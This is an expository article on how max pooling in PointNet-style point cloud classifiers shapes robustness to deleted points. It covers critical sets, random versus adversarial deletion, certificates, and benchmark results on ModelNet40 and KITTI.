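# Max pooling, critical point sets and robustness to deleted points in PointNet-style classifiers

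## Point clouds, PointNet and what it means to delete points

A point cloud is a finite set of points in three-dimensional space, usually a sample of the surface of an object or a scene. Each point has three coordinates and sometimes further attributes such as colour. The set has no order and does not record which points are neighbours on the surface. Earlier work on 3D shapes mostly converted the shape into a grid of small cubes (voxels) or a series of rendered images before passing it to a neural network. *PointNet* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2016) instead fed the raw coordinates to the network.

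PointNet computes a list of features for each point separately, then keeps only the largest value of each feature over the whole cloud, a step called max pooling. It classifies the object from those largest values. In its basic form, the output therefore depends only on the points that supply a largest value, called the critical set, so deleting any other point leaves every class score unchanged.

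Even if a classifier does not use most of its input points, an adversary can delete the ones it does use. It is therefore unclear whether this property can support a proof that no deletion of a given size changes the predicted class, or only explains why untargeted losses do little harm.

### Where point clouds come from and how they lose points

Most outdoor point clouds come from LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light, and most indoor ones come from RGB-D cameras, which record depth alongside colour. Software can also sample points from a computer-aided design (CAD) model. Kamal, Kumar and Prabhakaran (2026), in *A Survey on Deep Learning Architectures for Point Cloud Classification and Segmentation*, point out that clouds sampled from CAD models have no noise or hidden sides, while real scans have plenty of both. A sensor records only the surfaces that face it, reflective materials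 leave holes, and a distant object may return very few points.

Occlusion, where one object blocks the view of another, is the easiest of these losses to measure. *MR-LiDAR* (2026), a benchmark for roadside sensors, defines an occlusion ratio as the fraction of LiDAR points lost to occlusion. It reports that the point count drops substantially for all four of its sensor configurations as a target passes through the occluded stretch.

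Attackers can also remove points deliberately. *You Can't See Me* (2022) describes a physical attack on the LiDAR of self-driving vehicles that removes enough points to make the driving software miss obstacles. Someone with access to the data can delete points in software. *PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) classifies attacks on point clouds by whether the attacker modifies points, adds them, deletes them, or combines the three. Deletion is the most restricted of these in one respect, since the attacker can't put anything new into the cloud.

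Deleting a point here means removing it from the set without replacing it. This is a stricter test than masking. *What Remains and What Is Missing?* (2026) examined 3D models trained to fill in masked parts of a scene and found them unreliable when points were actually missing. During training, a placeholder had kept each masked point's coordinates, so the models still had access to the geometry.

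### ModelNet40

Nearly all the experiments on deletion use ModelNet40, a subset of ModelNet. Wu, Song and colleagues (2014) built ModelNet in *3D ShapeNets* by downloading CAD models from online collections, paying crowd workers to check the category labels, and then removing stray objects by hand, such as floors or a person standing next to the item. The full dataset held 151,128 models in 660 categories. ModelNet40, which became the standard benchmark, has 12,311 models in 40 classes of mostly man-made objects, with 9,843 for training and 2,468 for testing.

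A CAD model is a mesh of flat faces, so it has to be converted into points. Qi and colleagues sampled 1,024 points from each mesh, uniformly by surface area, and scaled the result to fit inside a unit sphere. Researchers still use this method. Ben Jmaa and Chaieb (2026), in *Low-Density 3D Point Cloud Classification*, use the same split and the same number of points, and the later networks they tested score between 92% and 94%.

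*Revisiting Point Cloud Classification* (2019) describes ModelNet40's objects as complete, well segmented and free of noise. Street scans have none of these properties. An experiment that deletes 100 points from a ModelNet40 cloud starts with points that cover the whole surface evenly, so its result may not hold for a scan that is already missing the far side of the object.

### Plain PointNet, step by step

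A computer has to store a point cloud in some order, but the predicted class should be the same for all n! orderings of its n points. *Advances in Set Function Learning* (Xie and Tong, 2025) lists three ways to achieve this. The first is to sort the points before passing them to the network. The second is to train on many shuffled copies in the hope that the network learns to ignore the order, though the copies can never cover all n! orderings. The third is to combine the points with a symmetric function, such as a sum or a maximum, whose value does not depend on the order of its arguments.

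Qi and colleagues chose a symmetric function over sorting, which seems simpler, because small movements of the points can scramble a sorted list. To prevent this, the sorting rule would have to arrange three-dimensional space along a line while keeping nearby points near each other, which no rule can do in general.

Plain PointNet is the version without the alignment networks described below. It starts with the point function h, a stack of fully connected layers with 64, 64, 64, 128 and 1,024 units. PointNet applies the same h to every point, turning its three coordinates into K = 1,024 feature values. During training, a normalisation step uses statistics computed across different points, but at test time it uses stored constants, so each point's features depend only on its own position.

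For a cloud S of 1,024 points this gives a table with one row per point and one column per feature. Max pooling takes the largest entry in each column:

u_j(S) = max { h_j(x) : x ∈ S }, for j = 1, …, K.

The vector u(S) of these K maxima is the global feature, and it contains everything the network retains about the shape. The head passes u(S) through layers of 512 and 256 units and a final layer that outputs 40 scores, one per class. The class with the highest score is the prediction.

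None of these steps fixes the number of points, so the network can take a cloud of 900 points or one of 1,024. If the software requires a constant size, one can pad a smaller cloud by repeating one of its points. Qi and colleagues did this when they ran the network on handwritten digits, and noted that the choice of point makes no difference, because a repeated value cannot change a maximum.

The effect of a deletion is easiest to see next to that of an average. Suppose the network averaged each feature over the cloud. Removing a point x would shift the average of feature j from its old value a to a + (a − h_j(x)) / (n − 1). Nearly every deletion changes the result, but with n = 1,024 each change is tiny. With the maximum, removing x does nothing at all to feature j unless x is the only point that attains the largest value, and in that case u_j(S) drops to the second-largest value. The drop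 can be large, and no factor of 1/(n − 1) shrinks it. Max pooling trades many small sensitivities for a few that may be big. At least the direction is certain: deletion can lower entries of u(S) but never raise them. (The class scores can still move either way, since the head may weight a feature positively or negatively.)

Qi and colleagues compared several ways of handling the unordered input on ModelNet40, and the maximum gave the best accuracy on intact clouds. They chose it more for this accuracy than for robustness.

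| Treatment of the points | Accuracy on ModelNet40 |
|---|---|
| Fully connected network, unsorted points | 24.2% |
| Fully connected network, sorted points | 45.0% |
| Recurrent network (LSTM), points as a sequence | 78.5% |
| Shared h, attention-weighted sum | 83.0% |
| Shared h, average pooling | 83.8% |
| Shared h, max pooling | 87.1% |

These figures come from one training set-up in 2016 and are not a general ranking. Sun, Koenig and colleagues (2020) made a similar comparison in *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks*, using adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked examples. The attack shifted points by up to 0.05 per coordinate and deleted none. PointNet with max pooling scored 80.5% on clean clouds and 16.1% under attack. With a sum it scored 76.3% and 25.1%, and with a median 84.6% and 7.5%, so the ranking under attack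 was the reverse of the ranking on clean clouds. Some later designs replace max pooling with attention-based pooling, and others, such as *Point-LN* (2025), combine max and mean pooling.

The full PointNet adds two alignment networks, or T-Nets. Each is a small PointNet that takes the whole cloud as input and predicts a matrix. The first matrix, 3 × 3, multiplies the coordinates of every point and is meant to bring objects into a standard pose. The second, 64 × 64, does the same to intermediate features. The two T-Nets, together with a penalty that keeps the larger matrix close to orthogonal, raised accuracy from 87.1% to 89.2%. They also increase the network from 0.8 to 3.5 million parameters and make the effect of deleting a point harder to analyze, because the deletion may change a matrix that acts on all the other points.

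### Random and worst-case deletion

How close a prediction is to changing depends on the margin. Let y be the class that the network predicts for the full cloud S, and let z_c(S) be the score of class c. The margin is

m(S) = z_y(S) − max { z_c(S) : c ≠ y }.

Suppose we remove a set D of k points and keep y fixed. If m(S \ D) is still positive, the predicted class is still y. If it is negative, another class now has a higher score than y.

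The effect of deletion depends on how D is chosen. In random deletion, the choice does not depend on the network. The usual experiment draws the k points uniformly and reports average accuracy over the test set. Since the ModelNet40 points were sampled uniformly from the surface, the remaining points are also a uniform sample, and the experiment tests only the effect of lower density. Occlusion does not depend on the network either, but it removes a whole region at once, so good accuracy on thinned clouds is weak evidence of robustness to occlusion.

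Thinning a point cloud evenly can greatly reduce accuracy. Ben Jmaa and Chaieb trained four later networks on 1,024 points per cloud and tested them on 64 drawn at random. The accuracy of PointNet++, a successor that applies small PointNets to local neighbourhoods, fell from 92.42% to 35.45%. PointMLP, the most accurate of the four on full clouds, fell from 94.08% to 4.29%, not far above the 2.5% expected from random guessing among 40 classes.

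In worst-case deletion, D is the set of k points whose removal lowers the margin most. A classifier can be far less robust to worst-case deletion than to random deletion. There are about 3.3 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 points out of 1,024. If only one of those choices changed the prediction, random trials would in practice never include it and the measured average accuracy would not reflect it, even though an adversary would need only that choice to succeed.

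### Failed attacks and certificates

Researchers usually can't compute the worst case directly, so they search for it with an attack, a procedure that uses some rule, often based on gradients, to propose a harmful D. If the attack succeeds, it shows that a deletion that changes the class exists for that cloud and that k. A failed attack leaves the question open, because the network may be robust or the search may have missed a harmful D.

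Sun and colleagues show, again with shifted points, that a defense can do well against an attack that ignores it and still fail against one adapted to it. DUP-Net discards outlying points and then fills the cloud in again before a PointNet classifies it. Under the attack used in its original evaluation, which was computed on the bare PointNet without the filtering, its accuracy was 84.5%, against 86.3% on clean clouds. An attack adapted to the whole pipeline reduced accuracy to 0.0%. The adapted attack also moved the points about twice as far on average, so the accuracies under the two attacks are not directly comparable.

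Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, defines a certificate as a mathematical proof that no perturbation in a specified set changes the prediction. For deletion, the set might contain every way of removing at most k points, and the proof has to show that m(S \ D) > 0 for each of them. The certificate holds for one cloud and one network. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) observes that a single counterexample refutes a certificate, whereas an accuracy figure already allows for individual failures.

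A failed certification, however, is as inconclusive as a failed attack. Most methods use a pessimistic bound because it is easier to compute than the true worst case, and Zhao notes that a loose bound may fail to certify a robust network. Some certificates are also only probabilistic. *PointCert* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes deterministic guarantees, which are always correct, from those that have some probability of error. If that probability is 0.001, about one guarantee in a thousand may be wrong.

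A certificate guarantees only that a prediction is stable, and *Position* (2025) points out that a wrong prediction can be certified just as well as a right one. Liu and colleagues therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test clouds that the classifier labels correctly and provably keeps at that label for a stated number of changed points.

For very small k, trying every deletion is enough to give a certificate. Qi and colleagues report that PointNet processes around 1,000 objects per second on a graphics card of the time. At that rate, checking each single deletion from a cloud of 1,024 points takes about a second, all pairs about nine minutes, and all triples about two days. Sets of ten would take some 10¹³ years. Faster hardware would shorten these times, but they would still grow as steeply with k, so a certificate for more than a handful of points has to bound the margin without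 checking every subset. Max pooling is an obvious place to start, because deleting any of a great many of those subsets leaves u(S) unchanged.

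## The critical set and the inputs that give the same output

The exact statement is the second of two theorems that Qi and colleagues prove about PointNet. Write f(S) for the class scores that plain PointNet gives a cloud S, that is, the head applied to u(S). According to Theorem 2, every S has two sets C and N, with C ⊆ S ⊆ N, such that

(a) f(T) = f(S) for every finite cloud T with C ⊆ T ⊆ N, and

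(b) C has at most K points.

C is the critical set, and N is the upper-bound shape, a region of space that usually contains infinitely many positions. If T is made only by deleting points from S, it lies inside N, so the only remaining condition is that T contains every point of C.

### The proof and its limits

For each feature j, pick one point x_j of S at which h_j reaches its maximum u_j(S). Let C be the set of picked points, and let N be the set of all positions p with h_j(p) ≤ u_j(S) for every j. Take any set T that contains C and is contained in N. Since T contains x_j, u_j(T) is at least u_j(S). Since every point of T lies in N, u_j(T) is at most u_j(S). So u_j(T) = u_j(S) for every j, and the head returns the same scores because it receives the same K numbers. This proves (a). Part (b) holds because there is one pick per feature, and several features may share a pick.

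The proof requires that h treat each point separately and that the head receive only u(S). The alignment networks in the full PointNet violate the first requirement. The proof does not assume continuity or training, so a network with random weights also has a critical set. Qi and colleagues state the theorem for clouds of exactly n points, which would rule out deletion, but their proof does not depend on the number of points.

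Every set T that lies between C and N gives the same output as S, but other sets can too. T gives u(T) = u(S) exactly when it lies in N and contains, for each feature j, a point that reaches u_j(S). That point can differ from x_j and need not belong to S. The scores can also agree when u(T) and u(S) differ, because the head can map different feature vectors to the same scores.

The theorem does not cover a second sample of the same surface. The new points would lie close to the old ones but almost never coincide with them, so the new cloud would not contain C. Extending the result to that case requires the continuity of h and a measure of distance between clouds, such as the Hausdorff distance.

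### How to draw the upper-bound shape

Finding C requires running the network once and recording which point supplied the maximum for each feature. N is harder to find because there is no simple formula for the region where 1,024 learned functions all stay below their limits. Qi and colleagues searched for it by placing points throughout a cube of edge length 2, which just encloses the unit sphere, and passing each one through h. They kept the points whose K feature values were all no larger than the corresponding entries of u(S).

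A picture made this way is a sample of N. A feature might rise above its limit between two kept positions, and the search does not check the space outside the cube. The picture shows roughly where added points are harmless, but it does not prove that a point is harmless at any position the search skipped.

In the same pictures, the critical points roughly trace the object's skeleton. Plots of single features help explain why. Qi and colleagues picked 15 of the 1,024 features at random and marked where in the cube each one exceeded 0.5. The marked regions differed from feature to feature, had various shapes and were scattered over the whole space. A feature that responds to one region takes its maximum, roughly speaking, from the point of the cloud deepest in that region, and N excludes any position where the feature would have a higher value.

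N therefore depends on what the network has learned as well as on the object. Qi and colleagues drew N for a teapot, a rabbit, a hand and a human body, none of which belongs to a training category. These upper-bound shapes had more flat surfaces than the objects themselves, which they attribute to training mostly on man-made objects.

If deleting critical points lowers some entries of u(S), the limits that define N become stricter, so N can only shrink. Deleting non-critical points changes neither C nor N.

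### A five-point example

Take a cloud of five points and a point function with three features:

| Point | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | **9** | 1 | 2 |
| b | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| c | 1 | **7** | 3 |
| d | 2 | 3 | **6** |
| e | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The column maxima are u = (9, 7, 6), and the critical set is {a, c, d}. Suppose the head computes the margin u₁ + u₂ − u₃ − 5.5. A real head is not linear, but a linear one is enough to show what can happen. On the full cloud, the margin is 9 + 7 − 6 − 5.5 = 4.5.

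| Deleted | u | Critical set afterwards | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | (9, 7, 6) | a, c, d | 4.5 |
| b and e | (9, 7, 6) | a, c, d | 4.5 |
| a | (8, 7, 6) | b, c, d | 3.5 |
| c | (9, 3, 6) | a, d | 0.5 |
| d | (9, 7, 5) | a, c, e | 5.5 |
| a and c | (8, 3, 6) | b, d | −0.5 |
| a and b | (3, 7, 6) | c, d, e | −1.5 |

Deleting b and e does not change the output, as the theorem guarantees. Deleting c almost changes the class, because the next-highest value of the second feature is only 3. Deleting d strengthens the prediction, because the third feature counts against the predicted class. The output depends on each critical point, but that point may be evidence for or against the prediction.

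The last row is less intuitive. Point b is not critical, and deleting it alone has no effect. Deleting a alone causes a drop of 1, because b then replaces it at nearly the same value. Deleting both causes a drop of 6 and changes the class, because the first feature falls to 3 without either of them. *Robustness of 3D Deep Learning in an Adversarial Setting* (Wicker and Kwiatkowska, 2019) describes the same effect in trained networks, where another point can become critical each time a critical point is removed. The pair {a, b} is also the most harmful pair to delete, although c is the most harmful single point. The effect of deleting several points is not the sum of their individual effects, so a list of individual effects does not determine the worst set of k points.

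### Deletion lowers the maxima and insertion raises them

In Theorem 2, the condition C ⊆ T limits which points one may delete, and T ⊆ N limits which points one may add. Qi and colleagues conclude from the theorem that neither small corruptions nor extra noise points are likely to change the output. But outside these limits, deletions and additions behave very differently.

Deleting points cannot raise any entry of u(S). The entries also cannot fall below zero, because PointNet's point function ends in a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero. *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (2021) lists this layer. As long as at least one point remains, feature j therefore lies between 0 and u_j(S). One pass over the intact cloud gives this range for every feature, regardless of which points the adversary deletes.

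Adding a point p changes each entry u_j(S) to the larger of u_j(S) and h_j(p), so no entry can fall, and the existing cloud doesn't limit how far an entry can rise. If p must stay inside the unit sphere, the weights of h set a limit, but it may be far above any value the object's own points produce. If p can lie anywhere, there is generally no limit, because the output of a network of linear layers and ReLUs can keep growing as its input moves outwards. In the five-point example, adding a point with features (0, 0, t), where t is greater than 6, gives a margin of 10.5 − t. Any t above 10.5 changes the class, and the margin decreases without limit as t grows.

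Deletion and insertion also differ in how many features they can change. Deleting a point lowers only the features for which it alone attains the maximum, while inserting one can in principle raise all 1,024. Some features are zero over the whole cloud, perhaps because they respond to a region where this object has no surface. No deletion can lower these features, but a point added where they respond can make them positive.

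Ren, Pan and Liu (2022), in *Benchmarking and Analyzing Point Cloud Classification under Corruptions*, measured the effects of adding and deleting points on ModelNet40, using networks that had seen neither change during training. PointNet scored 90.7% on clean clouds. When they randomly dropped 25% to 75% of the points, it averaged 87.6%, the highest of the nine existing architectures they tested. Adding between 10 and 50 points (10 is about 1% of the cloud) at random positions inside the unit sphere reduced its average to 12.1%, the lowest of the nine.

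The location of the extra points seems to matter more than their number. In another test, Ren and colleagues added 100 to 500 points in clusters around existing points of the object, and PointNet still averaged 56.2%. We would expect this if N is a region around the object. A point close to the surface has a fair chance of landing inside N or only slightly exceeding a few limits, whereas a point in empty space probably exceeds many.

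Training can reduce the damage from outliers. Qi and colleagues report that a PointNet trained with outliers was more than 80% accurate when outliers replaced 20% of the points. Max pooling is also only part of the cause. *Robust Point Cloud Processing through Positional Embedding* (2023) compares pooling functions and finds that the maximum leads to catastrophic errors under Gaussian noise or background outliers, while the mean and the median are robust. In the paper's own network, which uses randomly initialised embeddings, replacing the maximum with the mean reduced the error on corrupted clouds from 39.3% to 23.3%. In PCT, an attention-based network trained end to end, the same replacement barely changed the error, from 51.9% to 52.7%.

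Adding points can lower a classifier's accuracy even when they lie on the object's true surface. In *Learning to Sample*, Dovrat, Lang and Avidan (2018) trained a PointNet on clouds of 32 points, selected from the usual 1,024 by farthest point sampling, which repeatedly takes the point farthest from those already chosen. It scored 82.2% on test clouds of 32 points but only 46.6% on the full clouds of 1,024, which a person would find easier to recognise.

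Max pooling is a likely explanation. Each full cloud contains its own 32-point sample, so in plain PointNet every entry of u for the full cloud is at least as large as the entry for the sample. The head was trained on the smaller maxima and now received values outside that range. The network in this test also had alignment networks, whose own max pooling is subject to the same shift. The experiment does not show that insertion is worse than deletion in general, because a mismatch of this size is harmful in either direction. A plain PointNet that Dovrat and colleagues trained on 1,024 points scored only 29.7% when they kept 32 of them by the same sampling procedure.

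### Two definitions of a critical point

Researchers use the term "critical point" in two senses. Qi and colleagues define C as a set of points that attain a maximum, one for each feature. Wicker and Kwiatkowska call a point critical if removing it alone changes u(S). The two definitions select the same points unless several points share the highest value of a feature.

Suppose the five-point example also contains an exact copy of c, called c′. The second feature now reaches 7 at both c and c′. The construction in the proof of Theorem 2 takes one of them, so the critical set can be either {a, c, d} or {a, c′, d}. Under the single-removal definition, the critical set is {a, d}, because deleting either c or c′ leaves the other in place. But keeping only a and d does not preserve the output, since u falls to (9, 3, 6) and the margin to 0.5.

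Under Qi and colleagues' definition, all the points outside the critical set can be deleted together without changing the output. The single-removal definition guarantees this only for deleting a single point. If every point in a cloud appears twice, no point is critical under the single-removal definition, but deleting both copies of a point could change the class. Only the first definition can be used directly in a proof about deleting sets of k points.

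If removing a single point changes u(S), that point must be the only one that attains the maximum of some feature, so every valid choice of C contains it. Any other point can be left out of C by picking another maximiser for each feature where it attains the maximum. The single-removal set is therefore the intersection of all possible critical sets.

The literature does not distinguish the two very carefully. Wicker and Kwiatkowska define critical points by removal, but for PointNet they require the point's value to be greater than or equal to the others, which would count every point in a tie. Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *Fast and Simple Explainability for Point Cloud Networks*, require a strictly greater value, which amounts to the single-removal definition, and attribute it to Qi and colleagues. The program in Nezhadarya, Taghavi and colleagues (2019), *Adaptive Hierarchical Down-Sampling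 for Point Cloud Classification*, records the index of one point with the maximum value for each feature, then removes repeated indices. This gives a valid C, but in a tie, which point it records depends on how the software breaks the tie, and usually on the order in which it stores the points.

Wicker and Kwiatkowska also propose a test that needs no access to the inside of the network. It removes each point in turn and checks whether the final output changes. If the output changes, the point is certainly critical in their sense. If it does not, the result is less conclusive than they suggest, because the removal may still have changed u(S). Their proof assumes that all weights in the head are non-zero, but even then a ReLU in the head can be inactive, or changes in several features can cancel.

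The ReLU makes exact ties at zero common, although ties at positive values are rare because two positions in space almost never give the same value to many decimal places. If a feature is zero at every point, all n points attain its maximum. Counting every maximiser as critical would then make the whole cloud critical because of one inactive feature. Recording one index per feature instead adds an arbitrary point, often the first in the list. Such a feature requires no critical point, because any point that remains will also give it a value of zero.

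The theoretical constructions contain a different kind of tie. Qi and colleagues' first theorem states that a wide enough PointNet can approximate any continuous function of a point set. To prove it, they divide space into small cells and give each cell a feature that equals 1 everywhere inside it. All the points in a cell tie for that feature, so any one of them is enough to give the maximum.

Duplicate points, such as the copies that pad a small cloud, can make the single-removal test miss a critical point, but they leave u(S) unchanged. *On Transferring Transferability* (2025) extends this invariance to the limit of infinitely many points, where a cloud becomes a probability distribution over space. There PointNet gives the same output for any two distributions with the same support (the region the points occupy), regardless of how densely the points cover each part of it. Zero-padding,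 which replaces a deleted point's coordinates with (0, 0, 0), inserts a point at the origin and can change the output if the origin lies outside N. The paper therefore classes PointNet as incompatible with zero-padding unless one restricts the model.

### How large the critical set is

Part (b) of the theorem limits the critical set to K points, however large the cloud is. In a scan of 100,000 points with K = 1,024, at least 98,976 points could be deleted without changing the scores. Levi and Gilboa similarly prove that if there are more points than features, at least n − K points have a gradient of exactly zero, so moving one of them very slightly does not change the scores either.

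In the standard experiment, however, n and K are both 1,024, so the theorem allows every point to be critical and does not guarantee that any are redundant. Any redundancy comes from several features taking their maximum from the same point, and how often that happens has to be measured.

Dovrat and colleagues found that plain PointNet has an average of 429 critical points out of 1,024, or 42%, on the ModelNet40 test set. Each critical point supplies 2.4 features on average. In an average cloud, one can delete the other 595 points in any combination, which gives 2⁵⁹⁵ (about 10¹⁷⁹) smaller clouds with exactly the same class scores as the original.

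Wicker and Kwiatkowska computed the critical sets of 1,000 test objects, using clouds of 2,048 points. Most sets had around 450 to 500 points, a little under a quarter of the cloud. Dovrat and colleagues used half as many points and found a critical set only slightly smaller. This is consistent with the set's size depending mainly on the number of features, but the comparison is rough because the two groups trained their own networks and may have treated ties differently.

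Both figures are well below what chance would give. If each of the 1,024 features reached its maximum at a point chosen uniformly at random, independently of the others, the expected number of distinct points would be about 647 in a cloud of 1,024 and about 806 in a cloud of 2,048. Many of the trained features apparently reach their maximum at the same few places, such as the corners and tips that make up the skeleton in the pictures.

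A narrower pooling layer would guarantee more redundancy. With K = 64, at least 960 of 1,024 points would be redundant. Qi and colleagues found that widening the layer from 64 to 1,024 features improved accuracy by 2% to 4%, so narrowing it to 64 would lower accuracy by roughly that much. It would also give an adversary a shorter list of points to attack, which is why Wicker and Kwiatkowska argue that small critical sets are a weakness.

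Much smaller sets already occur in practice. In *Synthetic LiDAR Data Generation and Deterministic Downsampling for Point Cloud Classification*, Meyer and Reitmann (2026) placed the selection layer of Nezhadarya and colleagues in front of a PointNet to run the classifier on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small low-power computer. The trained layer reduced clouds of 1,024 points to 40 to 60 distinct points, and the classifier reached 88.36% accuracy at about 50 clouds per second.

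## Why random deletion does little harm

PointNet keeps most of its accuracy when a cloud loses half its points at random. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the critical set, the points that determine the max-pooled feature. Their explanation is often right when only one or two points are deleted, but it fails for half the cloud because a random deletion of that size almost certainly removes many critical points.

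### Accuracy with points missing at random

Qi and colleagues tested the plain PointNet that scores 87.1% on intact ModelNet40 clouds. When they removed half of the 1,024 points, its accuracy fell by 3.8 percentage points under random sampling and by 2.4 under farthest point sampling, which spreads the remaining points more evenly over the object.

VoxNet, an earlier network, divides space into a 32 × 32 × 32 grid and records which cells contain a point. When half the points were deleted at random, its accuracy fell from 86.3% to 46.0%, while PointNet's fell by 3.7 percentage points. VoxNet had the advantage of averaging scores from 12 viewpoints, while PointNet used one. The grid is so fine that many occupied cells probably hold only one or two points, so deleting half the points leaves an object full of holes.

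Wicker and Kwiatkowska retrained both networks and removed up to 95% of the points. They used ModelNet40 and also KITTI, which is a set of LiDAR recordings from a self-driving car. They cut individual objects out of the KITTI recordings for the networks to label as car, truck or other.

| Points removed at random | PointNet, ModelNet40 | VoxNet, ModelNet40 | PointNet, KITTI | VoxNet, KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
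| 0% | 82.5% | 76.1% | 73.0% | 71.5% |
| 25% | 79.4% | 60.9% | 72.5% | 55.5% |
| 50% | 78.2% | 39.1% | 72.0% | 30.0% |
| 75% | 74.3% | 12.3% | 68.5% | 13.5% |
| 95% | 35.9% | 2.0% | 40.5% | 6.5% |

Each figure comes from 200 test objects, so its standard error is around 3 percentage points, and the small differences near the top of the table could easily be due to chance. The procedure was slightly harsher than an ordinary accuracy test. For each object, Wicker and Kwiatkowska removed points in one random order until the network gave a wrong class. An object apparently still counts as an error even if further removals would have returned it to the right class.

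*PointCloud Saliency Maps* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) used random deletion as a baseline for its attack. On ModelNet40, PointNet scored about 89% on intact clouds of 1,024 points, 87.7% after losing 200 points, and above 80% after losing 600. The experiments used Qi and colleagues' code with its default settings, so the model was apparently the full PointNet with alignment networks, to which Theorem 2 does not apply.

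In all three experiments, accuracy declines slowly until well over half the points are gone and collapses only when very few remain. Because newly correct predictions offset newly wrong ones, a 3.8-percentage-point drop in accuracy may mean that more than 3.8% of predictions changed.

### How often a random deletion misses every critical point

In the average cloud that Dovrat and colleagues measured, 429 of the 1,024 points are critical and 595 are not. The chance that k random deletions all fall among the 595 is

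P(k) = C(595, k) / C(1024, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k points out of n. This gives 58% for one point, 34% for two, 7% for five and 0.4% for ten. For 512 points it is below 10⁻²⁰⁰. A random deletion of half the cloud removes about 215 critical points on average.

The size of the critical set varies from cloud to cloud, but at any plausible size, deleting many points at random is unlikely to miss every critical point, so such misses cannot explain why random deletion does little harm. In Wicker and Kwiatkowska's clouds of 2,048 points, about 475 of them critical, the chance of missing every critical point is 77% for one deletion and 7% for ten. Even a critical set of only ten points would stay intact about once in a thousand trials if half of a 1,024-point cloud were deleted. Wicker and Kwiatkowska correctly note that the chance of a random pick hitting a critical point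 equals the critical share of the cloud, but this applies to a single pick, and their experiment makes hundreds.

In the five-point example, the class can stay the same even when u(S) changes. There are ten ways to delete two of the five points. Deleting b and e leaves u(S) unchanged, and the other nine deletions change it. In seven of those nine, the margin stays positive, so the class does not change. Only deleting {a, b} or {a, c} changes the class, which leaves eight harmless deletions out of ten.

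### The next-highest values

A prediction can survive a change in u(S) if the maxima fall only slightly, or if the margin is large enough to absorb the fall. How far the maxima fall depends partly on simple counting. Rank the n points of a cloud by their value of feature j. After a random deletion of k points, the new maximum belongs to the highest-ranked survivor, whose average rank is

(n + 1) / (n − k + 1).

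When half of 1,024 points are deleted at random, the highest value left for a feature has an average rank of 2 among its original values. The average rank is 4 when three quarters of the points are deleted and about 20 when 95% are. Ties aside, deleting half the points leaves half of the features with their original maximum, a quarter with their second-highest value and an eighth with their third-highest. Only about one feature in 1,024 loses all of its ten highest values.

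This fits the curves well. Deleting up to three quarters of the points leaves nearly every feature with at least one of its highest-ranked points. At 95% deletion, about 7% of the features have lost all of their top 50 points, and accuracy has collapsed.

Ranks alone do not show how close the second-highest value is to the highest. In the five-point example, the top two values are 9 and 8 for the first feature, but 7 and 3 for the second. On a densely sampled surface, a point usually has close neighbours, and their features should be similar because h is continuous. The smaller accuracy loss under farthest point sampling is consistent with this, because even spacing leaves fewer gaps around the positions of the old maxima.

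More direct evidence comes from Dovrat and colleagues, who deleted the whole critical set of every test cloud and classified the remaining points. Accuracy fell only from 89.2% to 87.7%, and they concluded that "the critical set is not that critical". The deletion lowered every feature above zero whose maximum came from a single point. Such a feature often fell below its second-highest value, because the point with that value may have been critical for another feature and so deleted too. Accuracy still fell less than when Qi and colleagues randomly deleted half the cloud, although the baseline of 89.2% suggests a different network, the full PointNet. If random deletion did little harm because it missed the critical points, deleting exactly those points should have done far more.

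PointNet applies h to each point separately, so when some points are deleted, the features of the remaining points stay exactly the same. In a network that computes features from neighbourhoods, deleting points also changes the features of those that remain.

The evidence for spare margin is less direct. None of these experiments reports how far the maxima fell or how much margin remained, so the curves cannot separate the two effects. Qi and colleagues found that accuracy levels off at around 1,000 input points and that a PointNet given only 64 points, chosen by farthest point sampling, still performs decently. Much of the detail in a full cloud is therefore unnecessary for telling ModelNet40's categories apart, and a classifier may well have margin left when that detail is lost.

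Random deletion should also be fairly harmless with average pooling. If half of 1,024 points are deleted at random, a feature's average typically shifts by about 1/32 of its standard deviation over the cloud. The head could still be sensitive to such shifts, but this calculation does not depend on a critical set.

### Other networks under random deletion

Zheng and colleagues ran the same random baseline on PointNet++ and on DGCNN, which computes features from a graph of neighbouring points. With up to 200 of 1,024 points missing, accuracy stayed between 87% and 89% for PointNet, 88% and 90% for PointNet++, and 89% and 91% for DGCNN. Losing about a fifth of the points at random hardly affects any of the three, though only PointNet's design resembles the one in the theorem.

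The networks differ more when more points are deleted. ModelNet-C, the corruption benchmark by Ren and colleagues, scores each network by dividing its errors over five levels of severity by DGCNN's errors on the same clouds, so a score of 0.5 means half as many errors as DGCNN. When 25% to 75% of the points are deleted at random, PointNet scores 0.500 (87.6% accuracy, against about 75% for DGCNN). The attention-based PCT scores 0.528, and RPC, which Ren and colleagues designed from their findings, is slightly better than PointNet at 0.492.

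Training can reverse the order of PCT and PointNet. Ren and colleagues also trained several networks with WOLFMix, which deforms pairs of training objects and combines parts of them. PCT's score for random drops improved to 0.379, while PointNet's worsened to 0.577.

Dang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Point Cloud Analysis Framework Inspired By Primary Visual Cortex*, tested PointMLP on thinned ModelNet40 clouds. It scored 93.2% on standard clouds, 92.1% on 512 points, 86.6% on 256 and 37.8% on 128. At 512 points it lost only 1.1 percentage points, less than PointNet in Qi and colleagues' test, but its accuracy then fell much more abruptly than PointNet's. In Ben Jmaa and Chaieb's test, PointMLP scored 4.29% on 64 points, which continues the same decline.

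Much of the collapse apparently comes from the mismatch between training and test clouds, rather than from 128 points being too few to identify an object. When Dang and colleagues trained their own network, DC-CCNN, on a schedule that gradually introduced thinned and otherwise corrupted clouds, its accuracy on 128 points rose from 60.3% to 90.6%. The comparison did not include PointNet, so it is unclear whether PointNet would still have an advantage over networks trained this way.

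### A case where max pooling does worse

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Local Aggregation Operators in Point Cloud Analysis*, report a result that seems to count against max pooling. They compared operators for combining the features of neighbouring points inside one deep network. They trained each version only on clean data, to label the parts of objects in PartNet, such as the components of a chair. When points were missing at test time, four of the operators performed about equally well, and all four clearly outperformed a baseline called MaxPool.

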